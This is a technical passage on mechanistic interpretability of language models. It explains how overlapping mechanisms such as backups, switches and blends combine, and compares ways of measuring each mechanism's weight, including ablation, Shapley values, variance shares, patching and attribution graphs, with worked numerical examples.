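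A model can also know both facts and fail to combine them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) attributes this failure to a mismatch between layers, in which the upper layers specialise in converting representations from one form to another and do not carry out the second reasoning step. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would still work, which is one reason a shortcut could remain useful to a model that has learned both facts.

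*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether even the longer route proceeds step by step. It argues that answers to questions with three or more steps are better explained by the model recalling many related facts and then extracting the relevant one. Its interventions also suggest that direct recall has more influence in weaker models and on harder questions. The orderly Dallas–Texas–Austin chain may therefore be a special case.

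### Backing up: when either route is enough

The three connections that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2, described in the previous section, may back each other up. The model completed names almost perfectly when any one of them was missing, but usually failed when any two were.

Simple addition could produce the same pattern. Suppose each connection adds 2 to the logit gap between the right and wrong names, while the rest of the model contributes −3. The gap is then 3 with all three connections, 1 with two, and −1 with only one. Accuracy depends only on whether the gap is above zero, so removing one connection doesn't change it, but removing a second makes it collapse. Measuring the gap after removing one connection would distinguish the two explanations. It should fall by 2 if the contributions add, and hardly change if the remaining connections compensate.

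One mechanism can genuinely back up another in two ways. Both may always be active, and a later component responds no more strongly to two signals than to one. Or the second may become more active only when the first fails. This is called self-repair, and it complicates any estimate based on ablation (see the later section on self-repair).

Bayat Makou and colleagues point to a second possible case, in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Several pathways promote the answer in parallel, one collecting it from the written reasoning, another from the question, and another from worked examples in the prompt. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe these pathways as interchangeable, which would make them backups, but their effects could also simply add up. To show that the pathways are interchangeable, a researcher would have to disable one and find that the logits barely change.

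*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* accepts the stronger claim that GPT-2 has many circuits that can each complete the name. But these circuits depend on shared connections, as discussed in the previous section, which is a reason not to treat them as backups for one another.

### Switching: when the input selects the mechanism

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answered "Basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise, it replied that it was sorry but could not find a record of him.

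They traced the difference to a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks the assistant something. Features for familiar people and known answers inhibit this group. Jordan's name activates these inhibiting features, so the "can't answer" group turns off and the model can answer, whereas Batkin's name doesn't activate them, so the group stays on.

The prompt about Batkin also activates sport-related features, which promote the names of sports, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them. So the two responses compete on this prompt, while recognition of the name acts as a switch between prompts. Real cases can easily combine two of the four patterns in this way.

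Interventions supported most of this account. Activating the known-answer features for Batkin made the model name an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Inhibiting those features for Jordan sometimes made it respond with words that suggest uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model refuse to answer about Jordan, and most interventions had to be very strong to have an interesting effect. The identified features are therefore probably only part of the switch.

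Averaging can hide a switch completely. If the two kinds of input in the table at the start of this section are equally common, the average gap is 0 with neither mechanism active, 2 with only the first, 2 with only the second and 4 with both. Two mechanisms whose effects add on every input would give the same averages. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* similarly warns that a circuit built from averages over many examples can mix several mechanisms, so its method first groups the examples and then looks for a circuit in each group.

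### Why training would leave several mechanisms in place

A language model learns by reducing its prediction error, or loss, on a vast number of texts. For each token, the loss is

loss = −log p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A small increase in that token's logit reduces the loss by about (1 − p) times the increase. Training therefore strengthens any process that raises the correct logit, as long as some error remains and even if another process is already raising it.

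In the invented addition example, one path alone gives the right answer a probability of 9%, for a loss of about 2.5. Adding the second path reduces the loss to about 0.3, so training strongly favours learning both. Training favours a complete backup much less, because if the first mechanism already gives the right answer a probability of 99%, a second can reduce the loss on that input by only about 0.01. A backup is more likely to develop because it helps on other inputs where the first mechanism fails.

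The usual loss has no term for the number of mechanisms, so it doesn't directly penalise overlap. Many training runs include a small penalty on large weights, which could favour less overlap. But removing a shortcut that still helps on some texts would increase the loss. Copying and recall probably coexist because copying helps when a text repeats a name, while recall helps when the text hasn't yet given the answer. The two rarely conflict in ordinary text, so training does little to determine which has more influence after a false statement about the iPhone.

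A transformer's structure makes it easy for mechanisms to coexist, because a new one can add to the shared hidden state without replacing an old one. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) says that this structure allows factual recall to be interpreted as additive.

Chughtai and colleagues suggest two further reasons. Several simple processes need fewer successive steps than one complicated process, so they may be easier to learn. Softmax also limits the effect of small errors. If a subject head slightly raises the logit for "Rome", it does little harm as long as "Italy" ends up with a much higher logit.

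These explanations are arguments that the experiments above did not test. The researchers measured contributions to logits and the effects of interventions in finished models, which doesn't show why training produced the mechanisms. Chughtai and colleagues present their explanation as speculation. A more direct test would train otherwise identical models with and without a penalty for overlap, then compare how many mechanisms each has.

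### Tasks with one compact algorithm

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) generalise from findings like these, arguing that a language model is a mix of mechanisms at different levels of sophistication. Some reproduce memorised text or follow statistics about which words tend to occur together, while others connect facts or apply general principles. The crude mechanisms remain alongside the sophisticated ones, so we should ask which mechanisms produce the answer to a given task, not whether language models as a class understand or merely imitate.

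A serious objection is that some networks do replace a mixture with one compact algorithm. Beckmann and Queloz themselves discuss the best-known evidence, called grokking. A network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, then much later suddenly begins to get new ones right. Its internal complexity typically falls at the same time, as if it had replaced the memorised examples with a general rule.

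Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out the algorithm it had learned. They then copied its components into a larger network and trained that network mostly on subtraction. The larger network reused the addition circuits for both addition and subtraction. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds very differently, by combining an estimate of the sum's rough size with a calculation of its last digit.

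The objection shows that a mixture is not inevitable. It does less to weaken the claim about general language models, because these small networks had only one or two tasks, and any shortcut that didn't always work repeatedly caused errors in training. Haiku learned addition from many kinds of text, where a rough estimate or a final digit is often useful by itself. This difference in training plausibly explains the different results, though the models also differ in size and much else.

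A compact algorithm can also work by adding several terms. Chughtai and colleagues cite a study of grokking in support of their additive account. The network in that study learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. It computes several waves of different frequencies, all of which peak at the right answer, and adds them. This seems better described as one mechanism than as several, because the waves all depend on the same two numbers and do the same job.

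A model may use a mixture of mechanisms even for a narrow task. Beckmann and Queloz discuss Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. It developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers changed that representation, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Near the end of a game, though, the network seemed to rely less on this representation. The researchers suspected that simpler rules require less computation once few squares remain. If so, the network switches from a compact model of the game to heuristics, but this is still a hypothesis, and the heuristics have not yet been found.

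## What the relative weight of a mechanism can mean

Two researchers who agree that a model uses two mechanisms, and agree on every measurement, can still report different weights, because "how much of the answer is due to mechanism A?" has several precise meanings. Courts face the same problem when they divide liability for a harm. Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons* examines the different things people can mean when they call one cause more important than another.

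Suppose that mechanisms A and B both favour the right answer and that a researcher can switch each of them off. These are the (invented) gaps between the logits of the right answer and its closest rival:

| Active mechanisms | Logit gap |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| A only | 3 |
| B only | 2 |
| Both | 4 |

### Five measures of weight

Removing A from the full model lowers the gap from 4 to 2, a loss of 2. Removing B lowers it from 4 to 3, a loss of 1. By this measure, A has twice the weight of B.

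The researcher could instead start with both mechanisms off and turn one on. A alone raises the gap by 3 and B alone raises it by 2, so the ratio is now 3 to 2. The two measures differ because A adds 3 when B is off but only 2 when B is on.

The Shapley value is a compromise between them. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a game among players who cooperate. It is a mechanism's added effect, averaged over every order in which a researcher could switch the mechanisms on:

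value of A = average over all orders of [v(A and those before it) − v(those before it)]

Here v is the logit gap with the listed mechanisms on. A adds 3 if it is turned on first and 2 if it is turned on second, for an average of 2.5. B adds 2 if first and 1 if second, for an average of 1.5.

| Measure | A | B | Sum | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on removal | 2 | 1 | 3 | 67% |
| Gain when acting alone | 3 | 2 | 5 | 60% |
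| Shapley value | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 62.5% |

Only the Shapley values add up to the joint effect of 4, so they are convenient for stating each mechanism's share. The other two measures are more useful for practical questions. Someone who plans to delete A needs the loss on removal, and someone who wants to know whether A could produce the behaviour without B needs A's gain when acting alone.

A fourth measure concerns differences between inputs. Suppose that A acts only on inputs that contain one cue, B acts only on inputs that contain another, and each cue appears independently in half of the inputs. The gap is then 0, 3, 2 or 4 equally often, and its variance is 2.19. Analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, divides this total by source:

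from A: 0.25 × 2.5² = 1.56, or 71%
from B: 0.25 × 1.5² = 0.56, or 26%
from their interaction: 0.06, or 3%

The factor 0.25 is the variance of a cue that is present half the time, and 2.5 and 1.5 are the average effects of A and B. This measure can differ sharply from the others. A mechanism that adds 3 to the gap on every input contributes nothing to the variance, but removing it might make every answer wrong.

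The fifth measure is the share of inputs on which A determines the model's answer. The researcher chooses inputs on which A and B favour different answers and counts how often the model's top answer is the one A favours. In the earlier test with three clauses, the model gave the name predicted by position on 60 of 100 prompts, so position gets a weight of 60%. This measure ignores how much stronger one mechanism is than the other on each input, so a mechanism that is always slightly weaker gets a weight of zero.

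### Blends and mixtures

An average weight of 60% for A can describe two very different models. In a blend, both mechanisms contribute to every input. In a mixture, A produces the answer on some inputs and B produces it on others. Suppose that the effects add and that the full gap is always 4:

| Model | Inputs | From A | From B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | All | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Mixture | 60% | 4 | 0 |
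| Mixture | 40% | 0 | 4 |

In both models, A contributes 2.4 on average and B contributes 1.6, and removing A lowers the average gap to 1.6. After this removal, the blend still gives the right answer on every input, but the mixture scores the two answers equally on 60% of inputs and is unaffected on the rest.

The blend and the mixture also differ when the mechanisms favour different answers. With the same contributions, A determines the answer on 100% of inputs in the blend, because its contribution is always larger (2.4 against 1.6), but on only 60% in the mixture. Neither percentage can be worked out from the average contribution alone.

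Counting answers can mislead if the model samples its answers according to their probabilities, as chatbots often do. In a choice between two answers, the blend's logit difference of 0.8 gives A's answer a probability of 69%. Over many prompts, the model would give A's answer 69% of the time and B's 31%, which looks like a mixture. The two can be distinguished by the probabilities on individual prompts, since the blend gives A's answer 69% on every prompt, while the mixture gives it about 98% on some prompts and 2% on others.

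The components that favour "Italy" for the Colosseum form a blend, since they all act on the same prompt. The switch that lets Claude 3.5 Haiku answer about Michael Jordan but not Michael Batkin is closer to a mixture, in which different prompts use different mechanisms. A model can also blend two mechanisms in proportions that vary between inputs, so an average weight should come with a measure of that variation.

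### Interaction

The interaction is the part of the joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects:

interaction = v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

In the first example it is 4 − 3 − 2 + 0 = −1. A negative value means that the mechanisms overlap, and a positive value means that they achieve more together than separately. Two extreme cases show why a weight is incomplete without it. In each case A and B are interchangeable, so one figure applies to both:

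| Case | Neither, A only, B only, both | Loss on removal | Gain alone | Shapley value | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| Both are necessary | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | +4 |
| Effects add | 0, 2, 2, 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The Shapley value gives each mechanism half the credit in all three cases, but deleting A would leave the gap unchanged in the first case, eliminate it in the second, and halve it in the third. A researcher who reports only "50% each" leaves out the effect of deleting a mechanism, which is more useful to know than the split.

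Shares of variance have a similar problem. If each cue is present in half of the inputs, analysis of variance attributes a third of the variance to A, a third to B and a third to their interaction, whether either mechanism alone is enough or both are necessary. The two cases differ in the sign of the interaction, but squaring the effects removes it.

Comparing the loss when a mechanism is removed with the gain when it acts alone can show whether two mechanisms must work together or can replace each other. Heimersheim and Nanda make this point about patching. Disrupting one component at a time finds both parts of a pair that must work together, but misses two parts that can replace each other. Restoring one component at a time does the opposite.

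Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this difference to sort connections in GPT-2 into three types of logic gate. They classed a connection as part of an AND gate if only the disrupting test found it, an OR gate if only the restoring test found it, and an "adder" if both did. On the name-completion task, they then removed one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one connection from an OR gate had little effect, and for adders, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The sorting depends on each test's cut-off, so the team kept the circuits found by the two tests the same size. If one were much larger, some adders would look like AND or OR gates.

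The OR gates almost always joined connections with the same function, while the AND gates usually joined connections with different functions. Some of these OR gates may therefore contain several copies of one mechanism rather than two mechanisms that can replace each other.

Interactions in real models can be large. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured one in GPT-2 on the same task, where the logit gap between the right and wrong names was normally 2.57. Removing three heads that copy the right name to the output changed the gap by only 0.28, or 11%, because eight backup heads compensated (an example of self-repair). Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, which means the sum captures only about half of their joint effect.

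If removing two mechanisms together does more damage than the sum of the damages from removing each alone, their interaction is negative under the formula above, because each mechanism compensated when only the other was removed. Researchers who define interaction by the damage from removals, as Gong and colleagues do, get the opposite sign for a pair.

A score for each pair of mechanisms may not capture how three or more interact. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) considers a function of three binary inputs whose output is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Knowing only one or two of the inputs doesn't help predict the output, because it depends on all three together. Some standard measures give every pair an interaction of zero and so miss this joint effect. Others spread it over the pairs as scores of plus or minus 1/4, as if the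 inputs interacted two at a time. The proof covers only this function and others like it.

Aghilar and colleagues propose reporting three quantities for each part. They use the smallest gain it brings in any combination, the largest gain, and the gain when it acts alone:

unique = smallest gain
redundant = gain alone − smallest gain
synergistic = largest gain − gain alone

In the first example, A gains 3 alone and 2 alongside B, so its profile is 2 unique, 1 redundant and 0 synergistic. The profile is entirely redundant (0, 4, 0) when either mechanism is enough and entirely synergistic (0, 0, 4) when both are necessary, so it distinguishes two extremes that the Shapley value treats alike. The three numbers add up to the mechanism's largest gain, not to a share of the model's behaviour.

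### Logits, probabilities and accuracy

Weights also depend on the scale. If the model in the first example has only two possible answers, softmax turns the gaps into these probabilities for the right one:

| Scale | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Probability | 0.500 | 0.953 | 0.881 | 0.982 |

The Shapley values in probability are:

A: ½ × [(0.953 − 0.500) + (0.982 − 0.881)] = 0.277
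B: ½ × [(0.881 − 0.500) + (0.982 − 0.953)] = 0.205

The Shapley shares move from 62.5% and 37.5% to about 57% and 43%, although the network has not changed. A's share of the losses on removal rises from 67% to 77%, while its share of the gains from each mechanism acting alone falls from 60% to 54%. If the researcher measures accuracy instead and counts a tie as half right, accuracy is 0.5 with neither mechanism and 1 with either or both, so the Shapley shares are equal.

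A change of scale can even create an interaction. Suppose two mechanisms each add 2 to the logit gap and together add 4, so their interaction in logits is zero. In a choice between two answers where the gap starts at zero, the probability of the favoured answer is 0.500 with neither mechanism, 0.881 with either one alone and 0.982 with both. The interaction in probability is −0.28, because the second mechanism adds less once the first has brought the probability close to 1.

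The earlier sum of 36 and 59 shows the reverse. The two paths added in logits, but their interaction in probability was about +57 percentage points (74% with both, about 9% with either one alone, and 1% with neither).

The same caution applies to other measures of output. In a study of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) divides the effect of removing ten attention heads at once by the sum of their separate effects. The ratio is 0.96 for one form of sycophancy and between 1.27 and 1.48 for two others, and the paper takes the higher ratios as a sign of dependencies between heads. But it measures these effects by KL divergence, which is how much a probability distribution has changed. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. Two heads that independently shift the logits in the same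 direction by the same amount would together score about four times as much as one, or twice the sum of their separate scores. A ratio above 1 may therefore come partly from the use of KL divergence.

Logits are usually the better scale for studying how mechanisms combine, because the contributions of separate components roughly add in logits. An interaction measured in logits is therefore more likely to come from the network itself than from the softmax. Probabilities are more relevant to what a user will see. Either scale can be used, but a weight measured on one does not estimate the weight on the other.

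### The argument that interacting causes have no shares

So far the difficulty has been choosing among several measures. A stronger objection is that, when causes interact, there is no share to measure.

The objection comes from a dispute in genetics about how much of a human trait, such as IQ, is due to genes. Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin considers it absurd to measure their contributions by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

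Sober's 1988 essay *Apportioning causal responsibility* begins with a case where it does make sense to ask which cause contributed more, that of a particle accelerated by both gravity and electricity. Newton's law gives the gravitational force, Coulomb's law gives the electrical force, and physicists can calculate each without the other and then add them.

For a single outcome, the argument runs as follows:

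1. An outcome can be divided between two causes only if each contributed a definite amount to it.
2. A cause contributes a definite amount only if that amount does not depend on whether the other cause is present.
3. When two causes interact, the effect of each does depend on the other.
4. Interacting causes therefore contribute no definite amounts, and the outcome has no shares.

In the first example, A adds 3 without B and 2 with B. The logit gap of 4 is no reason to treat either figure, or their average, as A's real contribution.

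Scientists often respond by dividing the variance instead. Lewontin objects that this answers a different question, because an analysis of variance explains how cases differ from their average. He calls such an analysis local, since its result depends on which cases are in the sample.

The first example supports his claim. When each cue appears in half of the inputs, A accounts for 71% of the variance and B for 26%. If A's cue appears in 99% of inputs instead, A's share falls to 19% and B's rises to 80%. The shares change because A now varies much less, even though the network is the same.

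A share of variance also doesn't predict how the total variance will change if a cause stops varying. When each cue appears in half of the inputs, the variance is 2.19. Removing B's cue from every input makes the gap 0 or 3 and raises the variance to 2.25. Adding it to every input makes the gap 2 or 4 and lowers the variance to 1. Lewontin gives similar cases in which eliminating a source of variation increases the total.

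A trait can have a heritability of 1, meaning that genes account for all of its variance in a population, and still change completely in a new environment. Lewontin was mainly arguing against the belief that a highly heritable trait must be hard to change through the environment. Similarly, a mechanism that accounts for none of the variance in a model's behaviour on current inputs may be the best one to alter to change that behaviour.

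Lewontin allows one exception, which is when the effects add. Each cause then makes the same difference whatever the other does, so the sample no longer matters in that way. He warns against assuming that effects add just because an analysis of variance has found little interaction. In the first example, the interaction accounts for only 3% of the variance, but it reduces the joint effect from 5 to 4.

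### Local weights and stated baselines

The argument refutes the idea that every mechanism has one true share. It doesn't show that all weights are meaningless, because its second premise is too strong. Removing A while B is active causes a definite loss of 2, even though the loss would be different without B. This is a fact about this model under this intervention, so a researcher can report it along with those conditions.

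Some philosophers defend such comparisons. In *Causation comes in degrees*, Demirtas (2022) argues that one cause can be more of a cause than another, and asks, for example, which of two factories contributed more to a river's pollution. This example is like the two bricklayers, since each factory releases its own waste, but it is less helpful where causes interact.

Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, reports wide agreement that it makes no sense to credit either genes or environment for a single individual's trait, though one of them may well be responsible for more of the variation in a population. He also criticises using analysis of variance to measure this. For language models, the distinction between individuals and populations supports stating mechanisms' weights for a defined set of inputs.

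The result then depends partly on which inputs the experimenter chooses. *Diversity and its causes*, a later discussion of Lewontin's work, discusses whether an analysis should use a uniform distribution of genes and environments, one that suits the researcher's interests, or the one that history produced. An experimenter who builds equal numbers of prompts with and without a cue has chosen the uniform distribution. The resulting weights may not apply to ordinary conversations, where the cue might be rare.

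Even on well-chosen inputs, a difference between prompts does not identify the mechanism behind it. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises Lewontin's own examples for not clearly separating effects from measurable factors. If a language model has larger logit gaps on prompts with a certain cue, that is a result about the cue. Connecting it to A requires an intervention inside the model.

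A weight also needs a stated baseline, because it depends on what the researcher substitutes for the mechanism's output. Suppose A adds 3 to the gap on every input, regardless of B. A contributes 3 if its output is replaced with zero, but nothing if its output is replaced with its average, because the two are always equal. The zero baseline is useful for judging whether the model needs A at all, and the average baseline for judging whether A explains why this input differs from others.

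### The Shapley value as a convention

The Shapley value does not refute Lewontin's argument. It is a rule for dividing a joint effect when the facts alone don't settle the division. Its appeal is that, among all the ways to divide the whole effect, it is the only one that satisfies three axioms, which Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, set out as follows:

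- Symmetry: two players that add the same amount to every combination receive the same value.
- Dummy: a player that never adds anything receives zero.
- Additivity: if the effect to divide is the sum of two effects, each player's value is the sum of its values for those two.

In this setting the players are mechanisms. Kumar and colleagues were writing about features of the input, but most of their objections carry over.

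The first objection is to additivity, which game theorists have called less innocent than the other two axioms. Without it, one could divide the total equally among all players that ever have an effect, so A and B would receive 2 each in the first example. For mechanisms, though, additivity is a reasonable requirement, because it makes the average weight over a set of inputs equal to the weight calculated from the average logit gaps. Averaging will still hide the difference between a blend and a mixture.

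A more serious objection is that Shapley values depend on which mechanisms are listed as players. Suppose that a researcher mistakes two descriptions of B for two mechanisms and lists them as B and C. Either entry alone now produces B's full effect. A's Shapley value falls from 2.5 to 2.33, and the combined value of B and C rises from 1.5 to 1.67. If A and B could each produce the answer alone, the same mistake would reduce A's share from a half to a third. Researchers therefore need to establish which mechanisms are distinct before calculating their weights.

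The choice of which orders to count is also debatable. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal to count only orders in which causes come before their effects. If A acts in an earlier layer and B depends on it, a researcher might always switch A on first, and A would receive 3 of the 4 units. If B always came first, A would receive 2. The Shapley value averages the two orders, but nothing in the network generally justifies weighting them equally.

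Some combinations of mechanisms perhaps should not count. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that an explanation should exclude some sets of features, even though a game can allow every coalition of players. In a language model, switching off several mechanisms at once may produce internal states that never occur on real text. Kumar and colleagues raise the related problem that a model's output on impossible combinations of input features affects the explanation of its output on ordinary ones.

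The average can also hide a mechanism that matters. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero and an irrelevant one a value above zero. Something similar can happen with mechanisms. Suppose the logit gap is 0 with neither mechanism, −2 with A alone, 2 with B alone and 4 with both. A lowers the gap by 2 if added first and raises it by 2 if added second, so its Shapley value is zero, even though removing A from the full model would halve the gap.

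For two mechanisms, a researcher can avoid the convention by publishing all four values, from which readers can calculate whichever measure they need. Lewontin recommends something similar in genetics, where he says the real object of study is the norm of reaction, a table of the trait that results from each combination of genotype and environment. Such tables are impossible to obtain for complex human traits, because nobody can test the same genotype in a range of environments. An equivalent table is much easier to obtain for a language model, because a researcher can run the same prompt with different mechanisms switched off.

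But the table soon becomes too large. Ten mechanisms have 1,024 combinations, so researchers have to summarise them or leave some out. *MinShap* (2026) discusses an assumption that would make this safer, which is that a circuit that has no effect when added to a set of active circuits also has none when added to a larger set. The assumption fails when mechanisms A and B are both necessary, because A adds nothing alone but adds 4 once B is active.

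## Estimating weights by changing parts of the model

The weights in the previous section's tables require a researcher to switch each mechanism on and off. Suppose that patching experiments have traced position to two attention heads and the pointer to three others. The researcher can then estimate their weights as follows:

1. Fix the prompts and the measure, such as the gap between the logits of the right name and its closest rival on 500 lists.
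2. Choose what will replace the output of each set of heads.
3. Run every prompt four times: with both sets intact, with each replaced alone, and with both replaced.
4. Calculate the loss on removal, the gain when acting alone or the Shapley value for each prompt, then average over prompts.
5. Repeat with random sets of heads of the same size and depth, to see how much any disruption of that kind changes the gap.

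The estimate can only be as accurate as the first step, locating the heads. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, replaced every signal outside a circuit with one from a counterfactual input, and searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. A circuit that just passes this test can leave a fifth of the performance unexplained. Tigges and colleagues also found that, as Pythia models trained further, different heads took over the same roles while the algorithm stayed the same. A weight therefore applies to the mechanism, and researchers have to locate its heads again in each new version of a model.

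### Zero, average and resampled replacements

The usual replacements for a component's output are zero, its average over many inputs, and its value on a randomly drawn input (resampling). Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. They asked models whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with another that differed in one attribute and had the opposite answer. If a neuron has the value a on a statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m, then replacing its value with v gives a dose of

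dose = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, −1 gives it the partner's value, and 0 removes the difference between the two statements.

Suppose a neuron is at 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, and measure the dose on a scale where 1 keeps the neuron's value and −1 gives it its value on the partner statement. Setting the neuron to zero is not neutral, because the dose is −4 on the true statement and +4 on the false one, and in both cases the neuron signals "false" far more strongly than it does on either statement. Setting it to an average of 4 gives a dose of 0 for this pair, but −2 for a true statement at 5.5 whose partner is at 4.5. With resampling, the dose depends on the random draw. Because the same "removal" can be a different intervention on every prompt, it is better to choose the dose directly from matched pairs.

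The dose also affects how to interpret a share. In four models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Ahmad and colleagues set one or two neurons to their values on the partner statement, which reduced the gap between the right and wrong answers by 53% to 57%. Replacing the whole statement with its partner would reverse the gap, a change of 200%, and the same neurons account for only 26% to 28% of that.

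### Patching into a normal or a counterfactual run

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive exactly how the effect of disrupting a component in a normal run differs from the effect of restoring it in a counterfactual run:

effect of disrupting = effect of restoring + interaction

The interaction here is between the component and everything else in the model that differs between the two inputs. In the earlier cases, where the full logit gap is 4, the interaction is −4 if either mechanism is enough on its own, so disrupting them one at a time misses both. It is +4 if both are necessary, so restoring them one at a time misses both. Running both tests also measures the interaction.

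Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if the later layers respond linearly, and that its possible size grows with the distance between the internal states on the two inputs. They ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 models by each test and compared the rankings, where a correlation of 1 means complete agreement:

| Model and task | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Small, subject–verb agreement, one word changed | 0.996 |
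| Small, name completion, names swapped | 0.919 |
| Small, name completion, less similar counterfactual | 0.509 |
| Medium, name completion, less similar counterfactual | 0.15 |
| XL, choosing a later year | 0.10 |

A close counterfactual makes the choice of test matter less, but the resulting weight covers only the property that changed. When the tests produce different rankings, neither is fully correct. In the name-completion task, disrupting heads underestimated the weight of the backup heads, while restoring heads yielded almost no weight for those that detect a repeated name, because their output matters only when other heads are active too.

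Faster methods have the same blind spots. Exact patching needs a separate run for each connection, so many circuit searches use gradients to estimate all the effects at once. Chen and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that gradient estimates based on disruption find none of the connections in an OR gate, where any one connection is enough to produce the output. A search that removes connections one after another finds part of the gate, because the last connection can become necessary once the others are gone.

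### One set at a time or every combination

For n mechanisms, removing one at a time takes n + 1 runs per prompt, and testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With 20 mechanisms, the first method takes 21 runs and the second takes 1,048,576. Sampling can estimate the Shapley value without testing every combination. The researcher switches the mechanisms on in a random order, records what each one adds, and averages over many orders. A hundred orders of 20 mechanisms take about 2,000 runs per prompt. If a mechanism's added effect has a standard deviation of 1 across orders, the standard error of its estimated Shapley value is 1/√100 = 0.1.

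Random sampling can still miss a rare combination with a large effect. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) split the parameters of a 67-million-parameter language model into small parts and tried to identify which parts a given input does not need. Removing those parts in any combination had to leave the output unchanged. Removing them all together is too weak a test because their effects can cancel. If one part adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it. Braun and colleagues therefore tested random combinations and also used gradients to search for the most damaging one. A worst case cannot replace an average in a Shapley value, but it is a good check on a claim that some components have no weight.

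Even the total effect can be a poor denominator for a mechanism's share. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, which lowered the logit gap on name completion by 3.68. Replacing only the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered it by about 4.7, or nearly 130% of the total. The share exceeds 100% because replacing the remaining heads as well raises the gap again. Such a share is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the effects in logits, with their signs.

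### Reading direct contributions to the logits

Direct logit attribution, the method behind the Colosseum results, requires no intervention. The model converts the final hidden state to logits by comparing it with one stored vector per token. A component that adds the vector c at the final token therefore contributes

direct contribution = c · (u_Ann − u_Pete) / s

to the gap between "Ann" and "Pete". The u vectors belong to the two names, and s is the factor by which the model rescales the final hidden state on this prompt. One run gives the direct contribution of every component, and together with that of the starting vector they add up to the full gap (apart from any constant terms).

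*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, applies this to a one-layer transformer without rescaling. The model had to finish the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". The researchers split each logit into contributions from the current token, the attention heads and the feed-forward block. Each path gave its highest score to a different wrong token: " Mrs", "ely" and "ATION". The right token, "E", had the highest total logit because all three paths raised it somewhat.

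The method gives weight only to the last step of a mechanism. In the two-head copying mechanism from the first section, the first head may contribute nothing directly to the correct token's logit. Its weight would then be zero, even though removing it would stop the copying. A component's direct contribution also differs from the effect of removing it whenever later components respond to the removal.

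### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is meant to include the earlier steps. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic described the method in 2025, and Lindsey and colleagues used it for the Dallas and addition examples. The method starts with a transcoder, a network trained to predict the output of the feed-forward blocks from their inputs. The transcoder makes this prediction through a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Replacing the blocks with the transcoder gives a substitute model whose units are easier to interpret than neurons.

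The researchers then adapt the substitute to one prompt. They fix the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at their values from the original run. They also add error terms, the differences between the blocks' real outputs and the transcoder's predictions, so that the substitute gives the same output as the original model on this prompt. With the attention patterns fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. These contributions are the edges of the graph.

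To compare paths, the researcher can convert the edges into a feature into fractions of its total input, ignoring signs, then multiply the fractions along each path and add up the paths. If A is the matrix of these fractions, the total influence is

A + A² + A³ + …

where each further term covers paths that are one step longer. Suppose that the logit of "Austin" gets 60% of its input from a Texas feature, 20% directly from a Dallas feature and 20% from an error term. The Texas feature gets 80% of its input from Dallas and 20% from another error term. Then:

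two-step path: 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%
shortcut: 20%
unexplained: 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 32%

The error terms have no incoming edges, so researchers can't use the graph to trace the unexplained 32% any further. Some or all of it could belong to either path. Leaving it out would give shares of 71% and 29%, which look more certain than they are.

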